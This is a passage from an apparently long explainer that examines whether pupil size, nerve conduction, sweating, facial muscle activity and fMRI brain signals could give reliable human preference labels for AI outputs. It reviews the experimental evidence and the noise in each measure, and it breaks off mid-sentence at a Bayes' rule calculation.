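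Hess and Polt reported a similar effect for mental arithmetic in 1964, and this finding has been replicated. In the replication, pupils in the last 2.5 seconds before an answer were 9.1% wider than beforehand for 7 × 8 and 12.5% wider for 16 × 23. Three seconds after the problem appeared, though, the increase was larger for the easier problem (10.7%) than for the harder one (7.8%). A decoder that measured effort at a fixed moment could therefore rank two answers wrongly. Effort, like a long reading time, also doesn't show whether the reader liked the answer.

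Surprise has its own effect on the pupil, which Preuschoff and colleagues studied in 2011 with a card game. Players bet on which of two cards would be higher before they knew either card. According to *Eye pupil signals information gain*, their pupils responded more when the first card was very high or very low, which nearly settled the bet, than when it was a middling card such as a 5. An extreme card could mean a likely win or a likely loss, depending on the bet. In a similar game by Satterthwaite and colleagues, players chose a side after seeing the first card, and their pupils responded more to a 5 than to an extreme card. The first card gave the same information in both games, but in the second game players still had to choose a side, and a 5 made that choice hard.

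Surprise can widen the pupils even when nothing is at stake. *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli* reports that people's pupils were wider when an unexpected image broke a sequence they had learned. The difference began to emerge after about 0.6 seconds and was clear between 1.5 and 2.8 seconds. An expert reading a chatbot's answer might show the same response to an absurd error as to an ingenious idea.

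### Decisions

Pupil size comes closest to a usable label of preference when people are choosing. *Decision Making and Oddball Effects on Pupil Size* describes a 2010 experiment in which Einhäuser and colleagues showed people a series of numbers and asked them to select one by pushing a lever. Pupils were wider for the selected numbers than for the rejected ones. To rule out the lever push as the cause, the researchers then asked people to reveal their choice only after the whole series, and pupils were still wider for the chosen numbers.

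People can use pupil widening to predict someone else's choice. Naber, Stoll and colleagues (2013), in *How to Become a Mentalist*, filmed the eyes of three people playing a version of rock-paper-scissors. Players who watched the films won no more often than chance until the researchers told them that an opponent's pupils were widest around the time of the choice. Strauch, Greiter and Huckauf (2018), in *Pupil dilation but not microsaccade rate robustly reveals decision formation*, had people select letters and could predict the choice from their pupils even when the brightness changed. Pupil dilation distinguished selected from unselected letters better when people didn't have to press a key.

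But the pupil, like gaze, responded to the act of selecting, and participants in these experiments didn't need to like the number or letter they selected. The signal could still help someone who can't press a key, but that person would then be giving explicit feedback with their eyes.

Two other experiments involved options that people did value. In *How pupil responses track value-based decision-making during and after reinforcement learning*, people learned by trial and error which options paid best. In the two seconds before each choice, their pupils were wider when they had learned to expect more from the option they were about to choose. The value of the other option had no such effect, and the link disappeared after the learning phase. In *The art of the deal*, people accepted or rejected trades, and pupil size began to differ between accepted and rejected trades about half a second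 before the decision. The difference kept growing for at least 1.5 seconds afterwards, so much of the signal came after the person had answered. The researchers had expected wider pupils for accepted trades because they thought giving up the status quo would take more effort, which is different from liking the offer.

These results also make it hard to use the pupil as a measure of confidence. Pupils widened more for harder choices in Satterthwaite's card game, but in the learning experiment they widened more when one option was clearly better, which should make the choice easier. A developer who wanted to give uncertain labels less weight using pupil size would have to find out which pattern applied to their task.

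A more promising use might be to detect habits that distort people's judgements. de Gee, Tsetsos and colleagues (2020), in *Pupil-linked phasic arousal predicts a reduction of choice bias across species*, linked larger pupil responses to less biased choices in people and mice. *Task-irrelevant stimuli reliably boost phasic pupil-linked arousal* tested this link again in people who had to say whether a faint pattern was present. They tended to say that it wasn't, but this bias was weaker when their pupils responded more. The correlations averaged −0.21 and −0.30 in two experiments. If the same held for preference judgements, a large response might mark the trials on which an annotator relied less on a habit such as picking the answer on the left. But we could infer little about a single label from correlations this weak.

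### When the darker picture wins

Suppose an image generator produces two pictures of a harbour, one at dusk and one at noon, and a person sees them one at a time. The person prefers the noon picture and finds it more exciting. If the effects of light and excitement simply add up, the recording might look like this:

| | Dusk picture | Noon picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil before the picture appears | 4.00 mm | 4.00 mm |
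| Effect of the picture's brightness | −0.20 mm | −0.40 mm |
| Effect of excitement | +0.05 mm | +0.15 mm |
| Pupil while looking at the picture | 3.85 mm | 3.75 mm |

A decoder that picks whichever picture produced the wider pupil wrongly chooses dusk. The brightness effects are realistic, since the photographs that de Winter and colleagues used narrowed a pupil of about 4 millimetres by 5 to 10%. If both pictures were equally bright and each narrowed the pupil by 0.30 millimetres, the pupil would measure 3.75 millimetres for dusk and 3.85 for noon, and the decoder would correctly choose noon. But it would also choose noon if the person's excitement came from noticing that a sailor had six fingers.

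Showing the pictures side by side, as annotation tools usually do, also makes it harder to match a pupil response to the picture that caused it. In the image comparisons by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the viewing times and numbers of revisits imply that each visit to a picture lasted about half a second. A pupil response that peaks one to two seconds after its cause would usually peak when the person was looking elsewhere.

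The harbour figures have to be hypothetical because Hess, Bradley, de Winter and the others used photographs, drawings, sums, cards and trades in their pupil experiments, and did not ask people which of two AI outputs they preferred. Despite its title, *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (Kiegeland and colleagues, 2024) is about eye-tracking feedback, not pupil size.

### Controls

Mathôt and Vilotijević (2022), in *Methods in cognitive pupillometry*, point out that researchers have no agreed way to run these experiments and that methods vary even within a single research group. Most of the precautions deal with light, the pupil's starting size, the angle of the eye or leftover responses from the previous trial.

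Matching the average brightness of pictures doesn't fully control for the effect of brightness on the pupil. All ten photographs in the replication had the same average grey, but the darkness of the spot where people first looked predicted how the pupil had changed one second later, with a correlation of 0.89 across the pictures. The meaning of a picture can also affect the pupil. Mathôt describes an experiment in which pictures containing a sun narrowed the pupil more than equally bright pictures without one, but not when the pictures were upside down.

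These controls are awkward to apply to AI images. Bradley and colleagues could remove the colour from their pictures because they weren't asking anyone to judge it. A person comparing two generated images is judging their colour and brightness, so adjusting either changes the output being judged. Developers could instead leave the images unchanged, record the brightness at the point of gaze and correct for it in the decoder. But if people tend to like brighter images, this correction would also remove part of the preference.

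Screen brightness is easier to control with text, but it still varies with the length of the answer. On a white page, a longer answer puts more dark letters on the screen, which makes it slightly darker and could widen the pupil. A decoder might then favour long answers because of the darker screen rather than their content.

Baseline correction deals with slow drifts in pupil size. Researchers measure the pupil just before each picture and subtract that value from the later readings, so a change from 4.0 to 4.2 millimetres counts as +0.2. This makes no difference in the harbour example, because the two baselines are equal and brightness affects the pupil only after the picture appears. The correction can also introduce errors. *Safe and sensible preprocessing and baseline correction of pupil-size data* (Mathôt, Fabius and colleagues, 2018) shows that a blink during the baseline can distort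 the result by making the pupil seem far too small. If the tracker records 0.5 millimetres instead of 4.0, a later reading of 4.2 looks like an increase of 3.7 millimetres. Dividing by the baseline is worse, because the pupil then seems to have grown to more than eight times its size. *First steps into the pupillometry multiverse of developmental science* follows their advice to subtract rather than divide, and recommends comparing the corrected data with the raw data to catch such errors.

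The angle of the eye also affects the measured pupil size, because a round pupil looks like an oval from the side. If the eye turns 20 degrees away from the camera, a 4-millimetre pupil appears about 6% (0.24 millimetres) narrower in that direction, a change as large as many of the pupil's responses to a task. *From pre-processing to advanced dynamic modeling of pupil data* recommends correcting for this whenever people read or look around freely. Researchers can calculate the error from the positions of the eye, camera and screen, or include the gaze position in their statistical model.

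Finally, the pupil needs time to return to its resting size. In the arithmetic experiment, it was still shrinking after one problem when the baseline period for the next began. If an exciting first picture leaves the pupil wide, the second picture starts from a high baseline and its effect looks smaller. Bradley and colleagues showed each picture for 6 seconds and left 10 seconds between pictures. At that pace, a pair takes 32 seconds, about three times as long as the average trial in which Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded both gaze and a key press.

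### Reliability

Estimates of the pupil's test-retest reliability vary widely. Bényei and Pajkossy describe earlier studies, mostly clinical, in which the size of people's pupil responses was fairly stable over hours or weeks. They tested students twice, about 20 days apart, on a memory task. A five-minute version only partly confirmed their predictions about stability and performance, and a version of about 20 minutes confirmed them more fully. They also warn that some of the stability may come from eyelids and head movements, which affect the camera's measurements in the same way each time.

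*Reliability of task-based fMRI in the dorsal horn* measured responses to painful heat on two days and found a reliability of only 0.34 for pupil widening, compared with 0.77 for skin conductance and 0.72 for people's own ratings. Under classical test theory, these reliabilities limit the expected correlation between pupil widening and ratings to about 0.49. *Objective pupillometry shows that perceptual styles covary with autistic-like personality traits* found that differences in pupil size were noisy within a session but consistent between experiments.

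All of these figures measure whether someone who has larger responses than other people today will also have larger responses next month. A preference label requires comparing two outputs for the same person, and a person whose pupils always respond strongly will respond strongly to both.

The line drawings give a rough idea of how well the pupil can do that. On average, men's pupils widened by 6.2% for drawings of a naked woman and narrowed by 0.8% for landscapes, with a standard deviation between men of about 5 percentage points for each response. If the two responses vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a man's pupils will be wider for the naked woman about 83% of the time. For women looking at the same drawings, the figure is about 71%. Each estimate uses 16 seconds of data per subject, from two drawings of each kind. Two AI images made from the same prompt will rarely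 differ in how arousing they are as much as a nude and a landscape do, so their effects on the pupil should be much harder to tell apart.

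## Can nerve conduction or sweat and muscle signals carry a preference?

Researchers can measure nerve conduction more consistently than pupil size, but it can't carry a preference because the speed of an impulse along a nerve in the arm doesn't depend on what the person thinks. Sweating and muscle activity change from moment to moment. Sweating mainly reflects how strongly a person reacts, while facial muscle activity also partly indicates whether the reaction is pleasant.

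### How a nerve conduction study works

Doctors order a nerve conduction study when they suspect that a nerve is trapped or damaged. StatPearls' *Nerve Conduction Studies and Electromyography* (2025), a reference article for clinicians, describes how to test the median nerve, which runs down the arm to the hand. The examiner places a recording electrode over a muscle at the base of the thumb and a comparison electrode over a spot with little electrical activity. The examiner then gives a brief electrical pulse through the skin over the nerve at the wrist. The pulse starts an impulse that travels along the nerve to the muscle and makes it twitch. AAPM&R, the American academy for rehabilitation doctors, says the pulse is usually about 20% stronger than the level that produces the largest response, which ensures that every nerve fibre takes part.

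The latency is the time from the pulse to the start of the muscle's response. The amplitude is the height of that response, and it gives a rough idea of how many nerve fibres are working. One latency isn't enough to calculate the speed of the impulse along a motor nerve, because it includes the time the signal takes to cross from nerve to muscle. The examiner therefore stimulates the nerve again further up the arm and subtracts one latency from the other:

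velocity = distance between the two points / difference between the two latencies

*Hereditary Neuropathy with Liability to Pressure Palsy Presenting as Bilateral Foot Drop* describes a patient with an inherited condition that makes nerves vulnerable to pressure. Stimulating the ulnar nerve at the right wrist gave a latency of 4.10 milliseconds, and stimulating it 22 centimetres further up, just below the elbow, gave 8.50 milliseconds. The impulse therefore took 4.40 milliseconds to travel the extra 22 centimetres, a speed of 50 metres per second. Across the next 10 centimetres, around the elbow, the speed was only 17.1 metres per second and the amplitude fell from 6.9 to 2.0 millivolts, which places the damage at the elbow.

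In healthy people, impulses in the arm usually travel at 50 to 65 metres per second. Mahbub Alam, Siddik and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Normative Reference Values for Nerve Conduction Studies*, tested 258 healthy people in Bangladesh and found that the motor fibres of the left median nerve had an average latency of 3.01 milliseconds and velocity of 59.7 metres per second. Leg nerves are slower. The laboratory in *Clinical and Neuroimaging Features in Charcot–Marie–Tooth Patients with GNB4 Mutations* counts velocities above 50.5 metres per second as normal for the median nerve and above 41.1 as normal for the tibial nerve, which is in the leg. Conduction also slows with age. Fukumoto, Wakisaka and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased nerve conduction velocity may be a predictor of fingertip dexterity*, measured 55.8 metres per second in people aged 21 to 34 and 52.2 in people aged 60 to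 74.

### Why an opinion doesn't change the result

AAPM&R's *Physiological principles underlying electrodiagnosis and neurophysiologic testing* lists a nerve fibre's diameter, its insulation by a fatty sheath called myelin, and its temperature among the factors that determine how fast it conducts an impulse. Liking an AI's answer doesn't change the diameter or the myelin. The impulse is also all-or-none, meaning that a fibre carries it in full or not at all, so a stronger preference can't make it larger.

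Temperature can change within a session, and it strongly affects conduction velocity. StatPearls estimates that conduction slows by 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second for every degree of cooling, and recommends keeping the arm between 30 and 36 °C. Velocity could therefore differ by 9 to 15 metres per second across the recommended range. According to *Chronic Idiopathic Axonal Polyneuropathy*, a cold limb can make damaged fibres look as if they had damaged insulation. Stress can cool the fingers by narrowing their blood vessels, so a strong emotion might conceivably slow conduction there a little. But a thermometer would detect the cooling more directly, and neither measurement would show whether the person liked anything.

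Suppose a good answer raised nerve conduction velocity from 55 to 56 metres per second. Over 0.8 metres, about the length of an arm, the impulse would arrive after 14.29 milliseconds instead of 14.55. The equipment can measure that 0.26 millisecond difference, but the test varies by more than that from one reading to the next. For *Repeatability of nerve conduction measurements derived entirely by computer methods*, Kong, Lesser and Gozani (2009) tested 29 people twice within about ten minutes, using a device made by their own company. The velocity of the ulnar nerve around the elbow had a standard deviation of 1.35 metres per second between tests. The difference between two such readings therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.9 metres per second (1.35 × √2), almost twice the imagined effect. Warming the arm by half a degree would also change the velocity by about 1 metre per second.

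Two recent experiments tested whether mental or manual work changes nerve conduction velocity. Chenicherry, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of a Three-Hour Written Examination on the Nerve Conduction Velocity*, expected long essays to tire the hand and slow the median nerve. They tested 50 medical students at rest, after a three-hour multiple-choice exam and after a three-hour essay exam. The average velocities were 65.4, 64.2 and 64.5 metres per second, with no significant difference (p = 0.646). Almuklass, Al Mutlaq and colleagues (2026), in *The nerve conduction variables in relation to academic performance*, measured the ulnar nerve in one arm while 54 students used the other hand to fit pegs into a board. The averages before, during and after the task were 54.5, 54.7 and 54.0 metres per second. Neither experiment can rule out a very small effect, because individual students' velocities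 varied by 6 or 7 metres per second. An effect that small would be useless for labelling a single answer.

A related test, the H-reflex, is slightly more promising. An impulse travels up a sensory nerve to the spinal cord, crosses to a motor nerve and returns to the calf muscle, which takes 40 to 45 milliseconds according to StatPearls. The connection in the spinal cord can become more or less responsive, so the size of the reflex, unlike conduction velocity, can change with a person's state. But the examiner would have to shock the person's leg for each output, and a larger reflex wouldn't identify the better answer.

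No published study appears to use nerve conduction to infer liking or to judge AI outputs. The closest work in psychology concerns intelligence.

### Conduction velocity and intelligence

In 1984 the geneticist T. Edward Reed suggested that people inherit differences in the proteins that transmit nerve signals, and that these differences limit how fast they process information. If he was right, people with faster nerves might score higher on intelligence tests. Vernon and Mori (1992), in *Intelligence, reaction times, and peripheral nerve conduction velocity*, found correlations of 0.42 and 0.48 between conduction velocity and test scores in two groups. Other researchers had trouble replicating this result. Rijsdijk and Boomsma (1997), in *Genetic Mediation of the Correlation Between Peripheral Nerve Conduction Velocity and IQ*, collected the evidence, including studies by Barrett and colleagues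 (1990), Reed and Jensen (1991), and Wickett and Vernon (1994), and added their own measurements of Dutch twins at ages 16 and 18.

| Study | People | Correlation between velocity and test score |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon and Mori, first group | 85 | 0.42 |
| Vernon and Mori, second group | 88 | 0.48 |
| Barrett and colleagues | 44 | 0.00 |
| Reed and Jensen | 200 | 0.04 and −0.07, in two groups of students |
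| Wickett and Vernon | 38 | 0.02 and −0.12, for two stretches of nerve |
| Rijsdijk and Boomsma, twins at 16 | 312 | −0.02 |
| Rijsdijk and Boomsma, twins at 18 | 346 | 0.15 |

Vernon took part in one of the failed replications, which used the same intelligence test and procedure but tested only women. When he and Wickett reanalysed the 1992 data, the correlation was much stronger in men. Rijsdijk and Boomsma point to other possible reasons for the failures. Barrett's pulses may not have stimulated every fibre, and Reed and Jensen corrected for arm temperature statistically instead of controlling it. But the correlation in the twins was 0.15, far below Vernon and Mori's figures, even though the pulses were strong and the twins' arms were kept at 33 °C. At that correlation, velocity accounts for about 2% of the variation in test scores.

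The twins' velocities were also unstable over time. Latencies from two recordings in the same session had a correlation of 0.97, but velocities at ages 16 and 18 had a correlation of only 0.13. Rijsdijk and Boomsma suspect that the nerves were still maturing, at a rate that depends on genes, because identical twins' velocities had changed by similar amounts. Adults' results can also change over time. In *Reliability of a novel point of care device*, a portable device for monitoring nerve damage in diabetes had a reliability of about 0.9 for velocity within the first session, but 0.50 to 0.59 over 16 weeks.

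More recently, Almuklass and colleagues found no significant correlation between velocity and university grades. They found a few correlations between latency and other marks, but they tested many pairs of measurements without correcting for chance findings. One of these correlations linked slower responses to higher admission scores.

Nerve speed in the arm may not be a good guide to nerve speed in the brain. *Confirmation of Correlation between Brain Nerve Conduction Velocity and Intelligence Level* (2004) cites a correlation of 0.26 between intelligence and the speed of a nerve pathway in the brain among 147 male students. But Rijsdijk and Boomsma report that Reed and Jensen found no correlation between the speed of that kind of pathway and the speed of nerves in the arm.

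Like the estimates of the pupil's reliability, all these studies compare people with one another. Someone with fast nerves has fast nerves while reading either answer, so even a perfect correlation between nerve speed and intelligence wouldn't help label the answers.

### Sweating

The sympathetic nerves that activate the sweat glands in the palms and fingers respond to events. Researchers usually measure electrodermal activity by applying a small, steady voltage between two electrodes on the fingers. The current rises as the glands fill with sweat. The recording shows brief responses to events on top of a slowly changing level.

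Lang, Greenwald and colleagues (1993), in *Looking at Pictures*, showed people colour photographs for six seconds each while recording their sweating, heart rate and facial muscle activity. Skin conductance was higher for pictures that people rated as more arousing. Pleasantness ratings were related to facial muscle activity instead. The sweating that Bradley and colleagues recorded in their later pupil experiment fits this pattern.

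Skin conductance can therefore help tell whether an answer was gripping or dull, but not whether it was delightful or infuriating. It might still be useful alongside a thumbs-down, where a strong skin response could distinguish anger from mild disappointment.

Noise makes skin conductance responses hard to interpret. A deep breath or a cough can set one off, repeated events produce weaker and weaker responses, and some people hardly respond at all. People sitting quietly typically produce one to three responses a minute without any obvious cause. Someone who reads a 200-word answer at four words a second takes 50 seconds, so the recording will often contain one or two responses unrelated to the text. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded skin conductance while people compared chatbot answers. It averaged 3.06 microsiemens for chosen answers and 3.05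 for rejected ones. The average over a whole answer clearly doesn't work as a label, though it could hide brief responses to particular sentences.

### Recording from the sympathetic nerves

Researchers can avoid the delay in the sweat glands by recording the nerve signals that control them. In microneurography, they push a fine tungsten needle through the skin into a nerve, often just below the knee, and adjust it until they pick up bursts of sympathetic activity. Unlike a nerve conduction study, microneurography measures signals that the person's nervous system produces on its own.

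*Autonomic markers of emotional processing* (Brown, James and colleagues, 2012) used this method to record the sympathetic nerves of the skin in ten people. The participants saw two-minute blocks of 15 images that were neutral, erotic or of mutilated bodies. Nerve activity rose during both kinds of emotional image, and rose more for mutilation. A decoder that treated more activity as approval would therefore have ranked the images of mutilated bodies above the erotic ones.

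The method is also poorly suited to judging single outputs. The same nerves help control body temperature, so the recording includes bursts unrelated to the images, and a small leg movement can dislodge the needle. Brown and colleagues also compared blocks of images rather than individual ones. Sweating and narrowing of the blood vessels didn't always match the nerve activity, so direct recording does add some information, but that information is about arousal.

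### Smiling and frowning

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles. The two most relevant facial muscles here are the corrugator, which draws the eyebrows together in a frown, and the zygomaticus, which pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile. Electrodes on the skin can detect activity in these muscles that is too weak to produce a visible expression.

In *Effects of positive and negative affect on electromyographic activity over zygomaticus major and corrugator supercilii*, Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo (2003) recorded the smiling and frowning muscles while people experienced pleasant and unpleasant pictures, sounds and words. The frowning muscle was more active for unpleasant items and less active for pleasant ones, and it tracked pleasantness more consistently than the smiling muscle did. This gives it an advantage over pupil size and sweating, because its activity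 can indicate whether a reaction is positive or negative as well as whether one occurred.

People frown when they concentrate or squint at a bright screen, so a reader might frown at a good answer because it is difficult. Talking and chewing also activate muscles near the electrodes. Smiling depends partly on company. In *Sociality of solitary smiling*, Fridlund (1991) found that people watching a pleasant film smiled more when they believed a friend was watching it elsewhere than when they were simply alone, although they didn't report feeling happier. An annotator working alone might therefore smile very little at an answer they enjoy.

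Pleasant content is also different from a good answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a serious diagnosis may frown at an accurate answer and smile at false reassurance. Comparing two answers to the same question doesn't solve this, because the more accurate one may contain the worse news. Facial EMG is therefore most plausible as a label for outputs that people want mainly for enjoyment, such as jokes or pictures.

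### Muscle signals as commands

EMG can also collect a preference much more simply, by detecting a hand gesture that a person makes to indicate a choice. Kaifosh, Reardon and colleagues (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, describe a wristband that detects the muscle activity behind small hand movements. They trained its decoders on data from thousands of people so that they would work for new users without individual calibration. In tests, the wristband detected 0.88 gestures per second, and people wrote 20.9 words per minute by moving their fingers as if holding a pen.

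Someone wearing such a band could approve an answer by pinching their thumb and finger together. This would be explicit feedback. The decoder only has to recognise the gesture, which is much easier than inferring an opinion from a frown. If pinching takes less effort than reaching for a button, people might rate more answers, but each rating would contain the same information as a click.

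## How well does brain imaging measure what a person values?

Brain imaging measures a person's judgement more directly than sweat or muscle signals do, because activity in a few brain regions rises with how much the person wants something. But the recordings are noisy, and decoders that use these regions often predict a single choice correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Brain activity averaged over a group has sometimes predicted what the public would choose, even when the same people's ratings did not.

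### What fMRI records

fMRI detects changes in the blood, not the firing of nerve cells. When the cells in one part of the brain become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more oxygen than the cells use. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, disturbs the scanner's magnetic field less when it is loaded with oxygen, so the signal from that part of the brain becomes slightly stronger.

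According to *Beyond Self-Report*, fMRI can locate activity to within a few millimetres. EEG and fNIRS need less equipment but mainly pick up activity near the surface of the brain, and one of the two regions most closely linked to value lies deep inside it.

To look for value in the recording, researchers have people rate or choose items, then calculate the signal that a value-tracking region should produce. Each item adds a hump to this predicted signal that peaks several seconds after the item appears and is higher for items the person likes more. The researchers then search the brain for places where the real signal follows the prediction.

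In *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (2007), Knutson, Rick and colleagues showed people a product for four seconds, then added its price for another four, so the brain's response to the product peaked when the price was already on the screen. The researchers shifted their readings by four seconds to compensate. In an extra experiment with eight men, they showed the price four seconds later, and the activity related to price also came four seconds later.

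A chatbot's answer has no such clear-cut events. People read at their own pace, so researchers would need an eye tracker inside the scanner to know when someone read each good or bad sentence. Without one, they would have to use a single score for the whole answer.

### Where value appears in the brain

*The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined the results of 206 fMRI studies, which had 3,857 participants in total. The studies used rewards and penalties that included money, drinks, pictures and social feedback. For each point in the brain, the paper counted the studies that reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres.

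Activity mostly rose with value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which lies behind the lower middle of the forehead, and in the ventral striatum, which is deep in the brain and includes the nucleus accumbens. Of the 200 studies that found activity rising with value somewhere in the brain, 56% found it in the vmPFC and 72.5% in the striatum as a whole. Of the 77 that found activity falling as value rose, only 15.6% found it in the vmPFC and 28.6% in the striatum.

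Both regions responded when people made a decision and when they received the outcome, and they responded to money as well as to rewards such as food. This suggests that the brain values very different things on a common scale. That would help with labelling, because a joke and a tax calculation could then be scored on the same scale. But Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) warn in *Economic value in the Brain* that combining such varied tasks may give a misleading picture of which regions track value.

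The counts also don't measure how strong the signal is, because a study with a tiny effect counts as much as one with a large effect. The typical study had 17 participants. Such evidence can show that a region tracks value on average, but not that anyone could read a single judgement from the region's activity.

Other regions behaved more like the pupil. Activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain, rose in some studies and fell in others. Bartra and colleagues suggest that this region responds to anything important, good or bad. The ventral striatum may partly share this weakness. In *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, 18 people saw cues that announced rewards or punishments. Their vmPFC tracked only the value of the cue, but their ventral striatum also responded to how much was at stake, whether reward or punishment.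 Outrageous and excellent answers might therefore both activate the ventral striatum.

### Predicting one person's choices

Knutson and colleagues gave 26 people $20 to spend in each of two scanning sessions and offered them a total of 80 products at a quarter of the shop price. After each session, the researchers picked one decision at random and carried it out, so participants had a reason to choose honestly. Participants chose to buy about 30% of the products.

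When people went on to buy a product, their nucleus accumbens was more active while the product was on the screen than when they declined to buy. Once the price appeared, their medial prefrontal cortex (a larger area that includes the vmPFC) was more active and their right insula was less active. The researchers discarded refusals until purchases made up half of the data, then trained a decoder on these three signals. It correctly predicted 60% of the decisions not used in training.

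People's own reports were far more informative than the brain signals. After the scan, people rated how much they wanted each product and how much they would pay for it. These reports scored 0.528 on pseudo-R², a measure of fit where higher is better, while the brain signals scored 0.105. The two together scored 0.533, so the scan added very little. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the scan, because people gave their ratings after deciding, and someone who has just bought a mug may rate it more highly.

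The participants' earlier decisions avoid that problem. Each product appeared twice in a session, and participants repeated 87% of the purchases and 95% of the refusals they made the first time. Predicting the second decision from the first so gives a balanced accuracy (the mean of the hit rates for purchases and refusals) of 91%.

A brain signal would be more useful if it worked when people weren't choosing, since chatbot users mostly read. *Choice from Non-Choice* (Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2011) tested this, and *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) describes the design and reanalyses the data. Twelve people saw 20 items, such as CDs and lottery tickets, 11 times each during about an hour in the scanner. Afterwards they chose twice between the items in each of the 190 possible pairs.

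The researchers ranked each person's items by average activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and predicted that the person would choose the higher-ranked item in each pair. They were right 56% of the time overall and 83% of the time for the two items furthest apart in the ranking. The 83% comes from only 12 pairs, one per person.

People changed their minds on only 9.3% of the repeated pairs, so they were not the main source of the errors. Webb and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of the measurement error was about 4.7 times that of the natural variation in brain activity, which implies that error made up about 96% of the combined variance. They regard this estimate as an upper limit because their method tends to overestimate the error.

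They also fitted the relationship between activity and choice separately for each person, which raised the accuracy to about 60%. But the gain came from three people for whom the relationship was reversed, with less activity for the items they chose. For six of the twelve people, the researchers couldn't distinguish the relationship from zero. A model using only each item's price and Amazon star rating did better, at about 65%. Adding the brain signal raised this to about 70%, so the signal contained some information that the price and rating did not.

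*When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) found similar results for crowdfunding. The study scanned 30 people as they read about 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter and decided whether to fund each one. As in the shopping experiment, one decision was binding. *Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012) predicted from brain scans which of two food packages people would choose. The table compares the prediction accuracies, with 50% as chance.

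| Experiment | What the decoder predicted | Using brain activity | Using other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knutson and colleagues | Whether a person bought a product | 60% | 91%, from the person's earlier decision |
| Levy and colleagues | Which of two items a person chose after viewing them separately | 56% | About 65%, from price and star rating |
| Van der Laan and colleagues | Which of two food packages a person chose | Up to 61.2% | |
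| Genevsky and colleagues | Whether a person funded a film | 57.8% | 86.4%, from the person's ratings |

When Genevsky and colleagues added the brain signals to the ratings, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 85.7%, so the scan offered no benefit when researchers could ask people directly. Van der Laan's result came partly from a visual area at the back of the brain, so the decoder may have recognised features of the packages as well as how much people liked them. All of these experiments used goods or films, and people may respond differently to two versions of a chatbot's answer, which are usually much more alike.

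### Forecasting a crowd

Genevsky and colleagues chose 36 film projects that were still raising money, half of which later reached their targets. For each film, the researchers averaged the 30 participants' choices, ratings and brain activity and used the averages to forecast its success. They then repeated the experiment with 32 other people and 36 other films.

| What the forecast used | First experiment | Second experiment |
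|---|---|---|
| Participants' ratings and choices | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 59.1% | 61.1% |
| Activity across the whole brain | 67% | 64.5% |

The ratings and choices that had predicted individual behavior well barely predicted the crowd's. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex had helped predict individual choices but didn't predict the crowd's, while activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted the crowd's choices in both experiments.

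In the second experiment, forecasts based on the selected brain regions were right 61.1% of the time. Always forecasting failure would have been just as accurate, because 22 of the 36 films failed to reach their targets. The researchers describe balancing the two outcomes when they predicted individual choices, but not when they made these forecasts.

A simple rule based on the type of picture would also have done well in the first experiment. The film projects were divided equally between those whose main picture showed a face, a place or text, and 83% of the face projects succeeded, compared with 17% of the place projects and 50% of the text projects. Predicting success for every face project and failure for every place project, and guessing for text, would have been right for about 26 of the 36 projects, or 72%. This rule was chosen with the results already known, whereas the whole-brain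 decoder was tested on projects left out of its training data. Still, faces and places activate different parts of the visual system, so the decoder could partly be detecting the type of picture. The nucleus accumbens result is harder to explain this way because it remained when the researchers controlled for the type of picture.

Tong, Acikalin and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market* (2020). Several regions predicted whether a person would keep watching a video, but only two helped forecast how often and how long people watched it on YouTube. Activity at the start of popular videos was higher in the nucleus accumbens and lower in the anterior insula, and these signals improved on forecasts from conventional measures.

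Genevsky and colleagues explain the difference by dividing a choice into stages. People first have an emotional reaction, which the nucleus accumbens tracks, and then weigh that reaction against personal considerations such as risk and timing. If people share the first reaction more widely than the considerations, it should better predict what strangers will do. The explanation is plausible but not settled. PsyPost's *Neuroforecasting* notes that the early studies mostly showed that such forecasts could work, not why or when, and describes Genevsky's later research on what happens when the people scanned differ from the market.

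### Why a group forecast isn't a label for one person

Averaging brain signals across people removes much of the noise that makes individual predictions unreliable. Suppose a brain signal identifies whether one person likes a film 57.8% of the time, and 30 people all have the same taste. If the errors in their signals are independent and normally distributed, averaging the signals reduces the noise by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, and raises the accuracy to about 86%. The signal from any one of the 30 is still wrong 42% of the time.

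A group average can also mislabel individuals. If 20 people enjoy an answer and 10 find it patronising, a perfect group measurement shows that the answer is popular on balance, but using that result as each person's label would be wrong for the 10.

A reward model that learns one score for everybody already blends its annotators' tastes, so a group measurement could suit it. But Genevsky and colleagues scanned 30 people as they looked at 36 films to get 36 forecasts. The same people could have supplied 1,080 individual labels, one per person per film, by pressing a key. For each film, the scans would have to be as useful as about 30 key presses, which is conceivable only where key presses are misleading, as they seem to have been for Kickstarter.

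### What activity in a region implies

Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) rises when a person values what they are looking at, but activity there doesn't necessarily mean that they value it. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called inferring a mental state from brain activity "reverse inference". The inference is less reliable the more often the region is active for other reasons.

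The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) can also become active for many reasons other than value. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined 466 fMRI experiments and found that part of the vmPFC belongs to both the brain's value network and the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people aren't occupied with a task. A reader's vmPFC might therefore become active because an answer is good or because the reader has started thinking about something else.

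Bayes' rule gives the probability that the reader liked the answer:

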